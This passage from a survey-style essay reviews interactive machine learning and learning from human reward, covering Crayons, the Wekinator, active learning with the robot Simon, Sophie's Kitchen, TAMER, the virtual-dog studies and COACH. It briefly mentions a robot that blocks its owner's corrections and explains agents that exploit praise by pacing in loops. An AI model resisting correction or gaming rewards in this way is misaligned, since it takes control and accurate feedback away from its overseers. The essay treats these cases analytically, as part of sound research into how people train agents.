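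This requirement ruled out most of the algorithms Fails and Olsen considered. Neural networks classify quickly but took far too long to train. The nearest-neighbor method, which labels a pixel by finding the painted pixels most like it, needs almost no training, but it treats all features as equally important. It also gets slower with every example, and Crayons had to classify a whole picture in under a quarter of a second. Boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, selects features well but was also too slow to train. Fails and Olsen based these judgments on the known properties of the methods and gave no measured times.

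They chose decision trees, which classify a pixel through a series of tests, such as whether its redness is above a certain value. To build a tree, the algorithm tries tests on every feature and keeps the one that leaves the resulting groups least mixed. If a designer has painted 1,000 pixels, half of them skin, a test on redness might produce two groups of 500, one with 450 skin pixels and the other with 50. A test on brightness might split the skin pixels 300 to 200. The algorithm would choose redness, then repeat the search within each group, never using features that fail to separate the classes.

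Even this was too slow if the algorithm had to find the best dividing value for every feature. Crayons therefore looks only at the middle 20% of each feature's values, which guarantees that each test splits the examples into fairly equal groups. If every test halved them exactly, 17 tests in a row would be enough to separate 100,000 examples. The classifier learned less well this way, but Fails and Olsen accepted this because designers could correct it sooner and got a good classifier faster.

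Shah's car with sensors likewise relies on quick correction instead of accurate prediction. Fails and Olsen wrote that the classifier's goal was to reflect the designer's intent as expressed in examples, not to predict it in new situations, which is close to what Shah called narrow value learning. Crayons also avoids the problem of the office robot that blocks its owner's corrections. It labels pixels and does not choose actions for their future results, so nothing would lead it to prevent the next brush stroke.

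Fails and Olsen tested Crayons on four problems they had previously solved by ordinary programming. They labeled every pixel by hand in pictures for these problems, and five people with brief training then used the tool until their classifier agreed with 98% of those labels.

| Task | Fastest | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3 min 28 s | 7 min | 5 min 20 s |
| Paper cards on a table | 1 min 25 s | 3 min 35 s | 2 min 30 s |
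| Robot car on a carpet | 27 s | 1 min 28 s | 1 min 2 s |
| Laser spot | 11 s | 1 min 56 s | 39 s |

Fails and Olsen estimated that this was at least a thousand times faster than programming by hand. The gain is surely large, but the 98% target is lenient. It allows 1,536 wrong pixels in a picture of 76,800, and a laser spot is probably smaller than that. If so, a classifier that labeled every pixel as background could have passed without finding the spot. The hand-labeled pictures used for testing were also the ones people trained the classifiers on, so the times are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would work in a different room.

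Participants who painted a little, looked at the result and painted again finished sooner than those who painted a lot before looking. Those who tried to outguess the algorithm also took longer. Four of the five said they had mainly watched which parts the classifier got right and wrong. Amershi and colleagues regard this as evidence that people change their behavior in response to what the learner produces, a premise of a lot of later research.

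### When the user changes too

Five people is a small sample, but Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, observed the same thing among musicians. Their program, the Wekinator, learns to turn gestures into sounds or labels. The user makes a few gestures and specifies the sound or label for each. The Wekinator then trains a model, usually within seconds, and the user tests it by moving again. For example, a musician who has paired a raised arm with one sound and a lowered arm with another can try the positions in between to hear what the model does.

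Fiebrink and colleagues worked with seven composers, who met for three hours a week over ten weeks, and with 21 students, who each built two musical systems for a course. They also worked with a professional cellist, who used a bow fitted with sensors to train eight classifiers for properties such as the bow's direction, speed and position.

Users can check a model in the Wekinator by cross-validation or by playing and listening. Cross-validation trains the model on some of the examples, tests it on the rest and repeats this with different divisions, so that every example serves as a test once. Students played an average of 4.8 times per task and used cross-validation once. The composers never used cross-validation.

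Playing revealed faults that cross-validation could not. In an early version of one of the cellist's training sets, every example of one bow position was mislabeled. The model learned the wrong label perfectly and matched the examples held back for testing, because they were mislabeled too. In four of the six tasks for which Fiebrink and colleagues could make the comparison, the cellist tended to give lower ratings to models with higher cross-validation scores (correlations between −0.44 and −0.74). In the other two, the correlations were positive, at 0.65 and 0.93. These figures are rough because they come from one person's ratings of a limited number of models. But the mislabeled set shows a general weakness of human feedback, since comparing a system with the feedback it learned from cannot expose a mistake in that feedback.

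The musicians learned too. Ten of the students reported learning to give clearer examples, for instance by tilting a motion sensor all the way instead of halfway. The cellist found that a model kept confusing two bouncing strokes, spiccato and ricochet, and realized that her spiccato was too much like her ricochet. After she worked on her technique, both the model and her sound improved.

Twelve students changed their minds about which gestures to use. Some could not get the model they wanted, while others liked something unexpected it did. Several users practiced the gestures the model handled well, as they would practice the violin, and avoided the ones it got wrong. Composers sometimes wanted the model to surprise them, and added examples to make its behavior more complex. Amershi and colleagues conclude that the user and the learning system influence each other so closely that nobody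 can study the system in isolation.

None of this was a problem for the musicians, who could play whatever they liked, but it makes their satisfaction harder to interpret. On average, the students gave 4.9 out of 5 to the statement that their classifiers were reliable, but they had been able to choose gestures that the classifiers could tell apart. A user may be content afterwards because the system has learned what they originally wanted, or because they now want something it can learn. Shah feared that an AI system might steer people's wishes in this way. Some users' wishes shifted toward what the Wekinator could learn, even though it has no goal that steering them would serve.

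### What people say when they can say anything

Crayons and the Wekinator learn mainly from labeled examples. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) wanted to know what else people would tell a program if they could. They took 122 emails from the mailbox of an employee of the energy company Enron and had two algorithms sort them into the owner's four folders. They printed each email with the predicted folder and an explanation, which was either a rule, a list of keywords or a similar email from the same folder. Thirteen students with no computer science background spent 15 minutes on each kind of explanation. They could write on the paper, move it around and say whatever they thought might improve the predictions.

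Stumpf and colleagues coded 499 remarks. Many contained no advice, including 94 positive comments and 85 remarks that only showed that someone had understood the explanation. Another 161 suggested changes, and 100 were criticisms without a suggestion. When they examined the suggestions and criticisms in more detail, they counted 331 pieces of feedback about what the programs should do differently.

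Of these, 53% were about which features to use, usually particular words. Another 12% were about how much weight a feature should have. Some people wanted the program to use relationships it could not represent. One suggested filing a reply with the message it answered, and another thought a message belonged in the company news folder because the company's chairman had sent it. Stumpf and colleagues judged that the two algorithms could use about 27% of the feedback without major changes. A further 24% would also require common-sense knowledge, such as the fact that "qualifications" is a likely word in an email about a résumé.

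No program learned from these remarks, so the study shows what people are willing to offer but not whether it would help. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer tested one kind of richer feedback, letting people interactively select the features used by a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative. On average, this did not improve the program. Changes that looked sensible for the text on the screen could even make it worse on new texts by fitting it too closely to the ones at hand.

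The survey also describes a more successful study, in which Todd Kulesza and colleagues let people ask a text classifier why it had chosen a topic and then adjust the importance of individual words. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, though all ran into difficulties. They had thousands of words to choose from, and adjusting one could affect seemingly unrelated texts.

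People can also tell a program which mistakes matter most. ManiMatrix, a tool by Ashish Kapoor and colleagues, displays a table of a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions and lets users ask for fewer errors of a certain kind. For example, someone might accept more spam in the inbox to avoid losing a real message. The tool then works out the classifier's decision boundary to match. Beginners quickly learned to use it. ManiMatrix comes closer to learning values than LookOut, which never learned its utilities. Users see how a change in priorities affects the errors and can revise it if they don't like the result.

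### When the learner asks the questions

In all these systems, the person decides what to teach next. Active learning gives that choice to the program, which can often learn from fewer labels. Suppose a program must find the temperature setting, out of 1,000, above which a person considers a room too warm. If it asks about the middle setting first, the answer rules out half of the possibilities. Each later question can halve the rest, so ten answers are enough, far fewer than if someone labeled settings at random.

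The most common way to choose questions is uncertainty sampling, in which the program asks about the example it is least sure of. If *p* is the probability that an email belongs in a folder, a standard measure of uncertainty is the entropy

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is largest, at 1, when *p* is 0.5, and falls to 0 when the program is certain either way. For three emails with probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1, the entropies are about 0.29, 0.97 and 0.47, so the program asks about the second. Unlike an answer to LookOut, the user's answer is useful mainly for what it teaches the program about other messages.

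This method works badly when the program is confident but wrong. If the first email does not belong in the folder, the program has made a serious mistake but will ask about that email last. The overconfident robot in the off-switch game has the same fault.

Researchers usually evaluated active learning with an automated source of labels rather than a person, who might get bored. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon. Each teacher placed one paper shape above another and told Simon whether the pair was, for example, a house. A house was a pink triangle of any size above a square of any size and color.

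Simon had to discover which of six features mattered, namely the color, shape and size of each piece. After seeing one house, it had 2⁶ = 64 possible rules left, because each feature might or might not be part of the definition. It could ask the teacher to replace the pink triangle with a green one of the same size. If the new pair was still a house, the color of the top piece did not matter, and otherwise it did. Either answer would eliminate half the remaining rules, so six such questions would leave only one. Simon looked for pairs on which the remaining rules disagreed most, a method called query by committee.

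In an earlier pilot study, *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) hoped that the robot's questions would also show teachers what it had not yet understood. Preliminary results suggested that the questions could make teaching more accurate and efficient, but might also leave the teacher with too little control.

The larger study therefore varied when Simon could ask questions. All 24 people first taught it without questions, and six of them taught it exactly the right rule. In the other three sessions, Simon asked after every label, only under certain conditions (for example, after an example that taught it nothing), or only when the teacher invited a question. All three kinds of questioning led to higher accuracy with fewer labeled examples, and they did not differ significantly. But they did not save a significant amount of time, because people kept teaching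 after Simon had learned the rule.

The comparison with the session without questions is not entirely fair, because that session always came first and people had more practice in the others. Each way of teaching also used a different object, and people found some objects more intuitive. Still, the questions themselves plausibly helped, since people find it hard to remember which of 552 possible pairs they have covered.

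According to the survey, the constant questions annoyed people and gave them a worse understanding of how the robot learned. Some participants complained of being bombarded, and others said they had lost track of what they were teaching or had stopped thinking. These comments support the survey's account, but the original study's measured results are more favorable to questions. On average, people rated all three kinds of questioning as more enjoyable than none. They also estimated Simon's accuracy better when it asked questions. Without questions they overestimated it, which is the more dangerous error because it leads people to stop teaching too soon. With questions they underestimated it.

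Cakmak and colleagues also asked people to choose between the two more restrained kinds of questioning. Two-thirds preferred to invite the questions themselves, and the rest preferred to let Simon decide when to ask, mostly because it took less effort. Since people differed so much, the researchers thought the best strategy would depend on the user.

Teachers could also ignore questions from the robot, Simon. They ignored a larger share when Simon asked less often, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to ignore more when it asked all the time. Many of the ignored questions were useless. Simon could ask teachers to change only one piece at a time, so it sometimes requested a pair it had already learned as a step toward one it hadn't. Some teachers noticed this when they tested Simon on the pair, and one began to doubt that its questions were any good.

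Asking for labels may not be the most natural approach. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) distinguished questions about labels from requests for a demonstration and questions about features, such as whether the color matters. Georgia Tech reported that when volunteers played the robot, about 82% of their questions were about features. Stumpf's participants had also mostly talked about features, so people seem to prefer them whether they are teaching or learning. In the house example, asking whether the top piece must be pink provides the same information as asking about a green triangle, without anyone having to move paper.

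### What the loop requires of its user

People can only correct errors they notice, so what an interface displays affects what the system learns. Crayons shows the whole result on the screen, but nobody can look through a million photographs after each update, so the designer has to choose which ones to show. The original study of CueFlik, a tool that learns visual categories for image search, compared two displays. Amershi and colleagues report that people trained significantly better models when they saw only the best and worst matches than when they saw every image in order of its score.

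Errors may also become harder to find as a system improves. When Stumpf and colleagues used rules as explanations, some participants processed fewer emails if the predictions they saw were more accurate. The researchers suggested that flaws may be harder to spot when the program is usually right, and that beyond some level of accuracy people may no longer think looking for them is worth the effort. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because the study had 13 participants and the other two types of explanation showed no such effect. If it is true, continuing feedback becomes less effective as a system gets better, which is when people are likely to trust it with more.

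Trial and error also depends on mistakes doing little harm. A Crayons user can erase a stroke, and a wrong note from the Wekinator in rehearsal does no damage. When researchers added an undo function and a history of earlier models to CueFlik, people did more in the same amount of time and ended up with better models. One participant said that working without these functions had been like typing without a backspace key. The 2018 proposal, however, concerns systems that act in the world while people are still correcting them. If such an agent mistakenly sends a payment or deletes the only copy of a file, better training afterward will not undo it. People can rehearse with the agent first, as the students did before their concert, but rehearsal covers only the situations someone thought to include.

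The user must also be able to judge the output. A musician knows whether a sound is right, but Stumpf's participants were sorting a stranger's email. They disagreed with the program on 28% of the messages, and the owner's filing showed that they were right on 22% and wrong on 6%. On another 22%, they agreed with the program but the owner had chosen a different folder. If the owner's filing was correct, the participants caught only about half of the program's errors.

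The researchers could count the errors that people missed because they had the owner's folders to compare with, just as Fails and Olsen had pictures in which they had labeled every pixel. There may be no such answer key for the work of a more capable AI system. Shah's suggestion of AI assistants that help people evaluate results addresses this problem. Researchers in interactive machine learning had mostly avoided it by choosing tasks that users could judge for themselves.

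## Agents trained by human reward

A designer who painted skin pixels in Crayons showed the program exactly what each correction was about. Someone who trains an agent by human reward gives it only a number for praise or blame. The number does not show which action the person had in mind, or whether they were judging that action, encouraging the agent or hinting at what it should do next.

An early agent of this kind, Cobot, operated in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met to talk. Charles Isbell and colleagues, who described it in 2001, let it take actions on its own initiative, and users could reward or punish it. Cobot learned from this feedback through ordinary reinforcement learning, as if it came from the environment. But people tended to stop praising a behavior once Cobot seemed to have learned it, and a program that learns directly from these rewards will then lower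 its estimate of the behavior's value. In their 2008 paper on TAMER, a later system, Knox and Stone cite the Cobot research as evidence that people do not have a consistent reward function.

### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal examined what people try to communicate through reward. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie could turn, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. To succeed, it had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game had about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, gave Sophie a reward of −1 and ended the attempt.

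Participants could send a reward at any time by using the mouse to set a colored bar anywhere between −1 and 1. They could not give orders, but they could click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. The learning program treated all rewards alike, whether or not they were tied to an object, but Thomaz and colleagues recorded the clicks to find out what people meant.

Sophie learned by a standard method, Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q*(s, a) of the long-term reward for taking action a in state s. After each action, the program updated the estimate as follows:

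*Q*(s, a) ← *Q*(s, a) + 0.3 × [*r* + 0.75 × max *Q*(s′, a′) − *Q*(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward, s′ is the state the action led to, and max *Q*(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available in that state. The reward therefore always counts toward the action Sophie has just taken. Suppose all the estimates are 0, and Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf. The person clicks on the bowl and sends a reward of 1 to tell Sophie to pick it up. The estimate for putting down the spoon rises to 0.3, and the estimate for picking up the bowl does not change.

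People did this often. The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but eight participants gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 participants also rewarded the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Thomaz and colleagues interpreted these rewards as guidance about what to do next, since Sophie had not yet done anything useful with the object. In interviews, many people said they had used object rewards to point Sophie to the right thing, though some added that it "didn't seem to work".

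The participants also gave more praise than blame, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most already favored praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial suspicion that people gave more praise because Sophie improved. Some participants thought that Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Others may have given up on blame because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it. The study could not separate these explanations, which have different consequences for a designer. If praise is encouragement, some of it is not a judgment of the action, but if people stopped blaming Sophie for lack of a reaction, a more responsive agent might receive more blame.

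The number of rewards people gave per action increased over the first three quarters of training, and for many people it approached or exceeded one. Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire of giving rewards, as earlier research suggested. Participants said they came to realize that their feedback was helping even when Sophie did not respond at once. Several noticed that Sophie seemed to improve in sudden jumps, which is a fair description of Q-learning, since the results of an attempt often become visible only when the agent starts again. People also noticed that clicking on an object made no difference, and many stopped doing it. They were learning how Sophie worked, much as musicians using the Wekinator learned which gestures it could distinguish.

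The misunderstandings made learning less efficient but did not prevent it, since only one participant failed to teach Sophie the task. A software error interrupted four of the sessions, and some of the results come from the 13 people who finished the complete task.

### A Sophie that takes hints

The researchers then changed Sophie to suit its teachers. They added a separate mouse button for guidance, which let a person point to an object before Sophie acted. Sophie would then choose an action involving that object. With this guidance, Sophie learned the task in fewer actions and attempts, and failed less often while learning.

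Sophie was also changed to show people when guidance would be useful. Before acting, it turned to look at each object involved in the actions it currently rated about equally good. The more options it had, the longer it looked around. In an online version of the game, people gave 48% of their guidance when Sophie had at least three such options, up from 36% without this behavior. Simon, the robot in the active learning experiments, asked explicit questions for the same purpose. People were free to ignore Sophie's glances and did not have to interpret a question.

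The researchers also changed how Sophie responded to negative reward. When a person says "no" to someone who has just picked up the wrong tool, they usually want that person to put it down. In the new version, a sufficiently negative reward still lowered Sophie's estimate for the action, but also made Sophie reverse the action if it could. Ninety-seven people tried either this version or the original online.

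| Average per training session | Original | With undo |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Actions before the first cake | 209 | 165 |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the reduction in total actions was not. The benefit also depends on the task, because most actions in the kitchen had an obvious opposite. For example, Sophie could put down eggs she had picked up, though she could not take them out of the batter.

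*Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, concludes that an agent designed around these human tendencies learns more quickly and effectively. The experiments support this for a small, orderly kitchen. They also suggest that a single number was the wrong way to convey much of what people wanted to say. The improved Sophie got better instruction partly because people no longer had to express hints as rewards.

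### TAMER: predicting the trainer's reward

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, also used a single number as the reward, but their system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), treats that number as a direct judgment of an action, which the agent learns to predict. TAMER assumes that a person who rewards an action has already considered its long-term effects.

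If *H*(s, a) is the reward the trainer would give for action a in state s, TAMER learns an approximation, *Ĥ*(s, a), from the rewards it has received. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

a = argmax *Ĥ*(s, a)

This rule is close to the one Christiano later proposed for approval-directed agents. It uses no game score or other outside measure of success, so the trainer alone determines which behavior is right.

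In the version for Tetris, a video game in which the player stacks falling pieces to fill and clear rows, TAMER describes each possible placement by how it would change the board. It uses 22 features, including the height of each column and the number of holes, which are empty cells with a block somewhere above them. The predicted reward is a weighted sum of these changes. After each nonzero reward *h*, TAMER corrects every weight *w* according to the size of the corresponding change, *f*:

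*w* ← *w* + α × (*h* − *Ĥ*) × *f*

The step size α controls how far one reward moves the weights. Suppose α is 0.1, all the weights start at 0, and the agent makes a placement that creates two holes and raises the tallest column by one. The trainer presses the blame button, which counts as −1. TAMER had predicted 0, so the weight for holes becomes −0.2 and the weight for the tallest column becomes −0.1. For the next piece, a placement that creates one hole has a predicted reward of −0.2, while one that only raises the tallest column by one has a predicted reward of −0.1. TAMER chooses the second placement, though the trainer has never judged either one.

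The same mechanism makes TAMER try new actions. If the trainer keeps giving an action negative feedback, its predicted reward eventually falls below that of another action, and the agent switches to that one. Knox and Stone found this sufficient for their tasks, but acknowledged that it would not uncover good actions the trainer did not know about.

TAMER does not learn from silence, because the trainer may have looked away or left. This is cautious but may discard information. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) treat feedback as communication that depends on the trainer's teaching strategy, and with some trainers silence is evidence about whether an action was correct. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct actions and 5% of wrong ones, and otherwise does nothing. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence lowers the probability that it was correct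 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95), or about 17%. If the trainer instead only punishes mistakes, silence raises that probability.

### Tetris in three games

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had nine people train TAMER to play Tetris. Five had a background in artificial intelligence, and four had no background in computer science. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned without a person.

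| Method | Lines cleared in third game | Best average | Games needed for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster, but the best autonomous players eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. The early comparison slightly favors TAMER because the trainers had practiced with two earlier agents, and the table includes only their games with the third. Another version of the relational program had reached about 42 lines by its third game, but its developers rejected it because by the fifth game it had forgotten what it had learned.

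Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent any further. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning method, rather than the trainers' knowledge of Tetris, was the limit. Updating the weights in steps of a fixed size had also produced poor results in other Tetris programs, and a weighted sum of 22 features may be too simple to represent what the trainers wanted. They concluded that human reward is most useful when early failures are expensive, for example because they damage a robot, and that an agent could later fine-tune its behavior on an outside score if one exists.

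Tetris gave people time to respond to each placement. In the second test, Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb out. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for people to judge each action separately. TAMER therefore spread each reward over the recent actions that the trainer might have meant, assuming a reaction time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a person presses the button at the end of an action, that action gets no credit because it began less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The three actions before it get 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%, starting with the most recent.

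Nineteen people trained the car. Over the first five attempts, their agents did better on average than a standard learning program tuned for a run of 20 attempts. After that, the two were about equal. The agents of the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the program. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

An agent that spreads credit over its past actions still misinterprets guidance of the kind Sophie's teachers gave. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a version of TAMER for Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels, that also accepts feedback on what the robot is about to do. People scold a dog that is visibly about to do something harmful, and the paper argues that a robot could likewise learn to avoid a catastrophe without first causing one. This would help with irreversible mistakes if people can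 tell what the robot intends.

### Why TAMER counts only immediate reward

TAMER is myopic, meaning that it chooses the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores later rewards. This prevents a serious misinterpretation of praise.

Suppose a trainer wants an agent to walk along a path to a door. Every step on the path earns 1, whichever way the agent is walking. Going through the door earns 5 and ends the task. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up future rewards but discounts later ones. With a discount of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, and a reward two steps later for 81%. An agent that walks straight to the door and reaches it on the third step gets

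1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.95

An agent that paces back and forth on the path forever gets

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

The second agent reads the numbers correctly but will never enter the house, because it treats each 1 as reward to collect, while the trainer meant it as "so far, so good". A myopic agent at the door goes in because 5 is more than 1.

How far ahead the agent looks also matters. At the door, the agent gains more by taking another step on the path and coming back than by entering now only if the discount is high enough. In the simplest case, where it can earn 1 and still be at the door for its next move, waiting is better when 1 + 5 × discount is greater than 5, so the trap begins when the discount exceeds 0.8. If the agent needs an extra step to come back, it earns 1 for that too, and the threshold is the same. Sophie's discount was 0.75, low enough to avoid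 this trap. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, found that all five earlier projects they knew of had also used a fairly short-sighted agent, though none as short-sighted as TAMER.

A myopic agent still needs a careful trainer. If the trainer gives a reward of 1 for a step in either direction when the agent is two tiles from the door, the agent has no reason to prefer the step toward it. The trainer has to praise only steps toward the door, and in a longer task has to judge every stage this way. Knox and colleagues accept this need to "micromanage" the agent as TAMER's main disadvantage. A farsighted agent could in principle work out the intermediate steps from a reward at the door.

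### Training a virtual dog

People might avoid the trap by adjusting their rewards. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). The dog had to follow a path around a garden to reach a house, on a grid of nine tiles. After each move, participants chose a response on a scale from −1 (an uncomfortable shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praising in between.

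In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 moves by 24 different dogs, covering every possible move on the grid, so the researchers could add up what a single dog would receive on any route. One loop followed part of the path and returned to its start through the garden. Walking it once earned an average of +1.20, and the responses of 36 of the 39 people gave it a positive total. About nine in ten people also thought that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, and that sequence is much like the one their own responses would produce on the loop.

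Ho and colleagues compared two accounts of how people used rewards. If people think of rewards as incentives, they should avoid such loops, since a dog that wants as much reward as possible would exploit them. If they think of rewards as signals that an action was right or wrong, a loop does no harm, because the dog isn't trying to collect signals. Seventeen people closely matched the second account, praising correct moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, as in the example with the door. Only one person gave rewards that would have worked as incentives.

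The second group poses a problem for both accounts. Their praise is not a reliable sign that an individual move was correct, so even TAMER would have trouble learning from it. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. Most had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they had not simply misunderstood it.

The dogs in this experiment had no history, and nobody had a chance to see one exploit the rewards. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. It appeared to improve until it behaved perfectly on the sixth and seventh days, and on the eighth it walked around the loop. The net reward for the loop still averaged +0.67, but it was positive for only 24 of the 37 trainers. Praise for correct steps also declined as the dog got better, though it remained positive. The dog's movements were scripted,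 so its trainers never saw it respond to their feedback.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a longer study by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, dealt with both this limitation and a possible ambiguity in the scale. One group of 40 people could give only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 could give only verbal ones. Thirty-six people in the first group and 35 in the second created at least one profitable loop, so people used even biscuits as messages. In further experiments, participants taught programs that learned from their responses, some by maximizing reward and some by interpreting it as a signal. Ho and colleagues again found a strong bias toward communication. This is better evidence than the experiment with the scripted dog, because these participants could see when their rewards were having the wrong effect.

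Michael Littman, a computer scientist and co-author of both studies, described in a talk the rewards that a reward-maximizing dog would need. The dog should get a positive reward at the door, a large penalty in the flowers, and a small penalty for each step on the path, so that it hurries. If the penalty for each step on the path is 0.1 in the example above, reaching the door on the third step is worth 3.86 and pacing forever is worth −1. The agent now goes to the door, but the trainer has to mildly punish it for each correct step along the way, which few people would think to do.

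Knox and Stone later tried to combine natural human reward with foresight. In 2013 they published an algorithm that, as far as they knew, was the first to learn successfully from human reward without being myopic. They demonstrated such agents on a simple grid, and TAMER remained better at many complex tasks. A designer can also change what happens at the goal. If the agent in the example returned to the start after reaching the door, instead of stopping, it could collect 5.95 on every lap. Walking laps forever would be worth 5.95 / (1 − 0.729), or about 22, which is more than pacing would earn. The same praise then produces the right behavior, because reaching the door no longer ends the reward.

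### COACH: praise compared with habit

Both TAMER and the simple signaling account have difficulty with the declining praise in the eight-day experiment. If a correct step deserves a fixed reward, there is no reason for the reward to shrink as the dog improves. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a paper that Shah's series cites, proposed that people judge an action against what the learner currently does. Reinforcement learning already has a name for such a comparison. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent usually does in that state:

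*A*(s, a) = *Q*(s, a) − *V*(s)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the long-term value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then continuing as usual, and *V*(*s*) is the average value of the agent's usual behavior from *s*. Suppose a dog can reach the house through the flowers, across the lawn or along the path, and its owner values these routes at 0, 6 and 10. The feedback the dog should get for each route depends on which route it usually takes.

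| Dog's usual route | Flowers | Lawn | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Lawn | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Path | −10 | −4 | 0 |

A dog's owner would rather it cross the lawn than trample the flowers, and would most like it to take the path. The owner praises the dog for crossing the lawn while it still tramples the flowers, but scolds it for crossing the lawn once it knows the path. As the dog improves, the owner's praise for taking the path shrinks from 10 to 4 and then to nothing, although the owner's view of the routes hasn't changed.

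These changes can mislead an agent that stores predicted rewards. Suppose the dog first discovers the lawn and receives +6. Once crossing the lawn has become a habit, it tries the path and receives +4. An agent that compares the two numbers goes back to the lawn. TAMER ignores silence, so the owner can't correct it by withholding praise and has to start giving negative feedback when the dog crosses the lawn. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards, so they chose a learning method that gives recent feedback more weight. But that helps only when the trainer gives new feedback on the old behavior.

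MacGlashan and colleagues built the comparison into the learning rule. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), adapts a common design in which one part of a program, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their advantage. In COACH, the person replaces the critic. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, and *f* for the person's feedback on action a, the basic update is

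θ ← θ + α × *f* × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction in which θ must change to make the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, blame moves it the opposite way, and zero feedback leaves it unchanged. For example, a dog that takes the lawn and the path equally often has an average of 8, so the feedback for taking the path should be +2. With a single adjustable number and a step size of 0.1, one such reward raises the probability of the path from 50% to about 52.5%. Once the dog takes the path consistently, the feedback falls to zero and the habit stays. Cobot would have treated the same lack of feedback as a loss of reward.

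COACH also removes the incentive to pace back and forth. It never adds up praise over time, and feedback that measures advantage averages zero over the agent's usual behavior. An agent that habitually paced would therefore get nothing for it on average. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that, under policy-dependent feedback, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. They say earlier algorithms for learning from human reward lacked this property.

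The guarantee requires people's feedback to behave like an advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues tested part of this in a user study. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), people watched a prepared series of good, average or bad behaviors and gave feedback on them. Their feedback depended on the quality of the behavior they had already seen. This supports the idea that people judge an action against the agent's usual behavior, and counts against any method that assumes a fixed reward for each action. It does not establish that the numbers people give are advantages, because they would also need to be the right size. A trainer who praises everything a little would keep strengthening whatever the agent already does.

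The researchers also used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. A human trainer taught it several behaviors, including following and navigation. The trainer praised partial improvements before demanding more, and combined simpler behaviors the robot had already learned into more complex ones. This case study shows that the method can work on a physical robot, but not how well ordinary users would do with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks, which learned from human feedback and the raw pixels of Minecraft, a three-dimensional video game.

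COACH also depends on the trainer knowing what the agent usually does. In the eight-day experiment with the virtual dog, people's ratings of the dog's ability closely followed its actual level, with an average correlation of 0.93. But they were watching one dog on nine tiles. MacGlashan and colleagues left to future research how people form a picture of an agent's policy and how that picture differs from the actual policy. If a trainer thinks an agent still tramples the flowers when it has already learned to take the path, they will praise it for crossing the lawn, and COACH will make the agent's behavior worse.

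## The 2014 approval-directed agent

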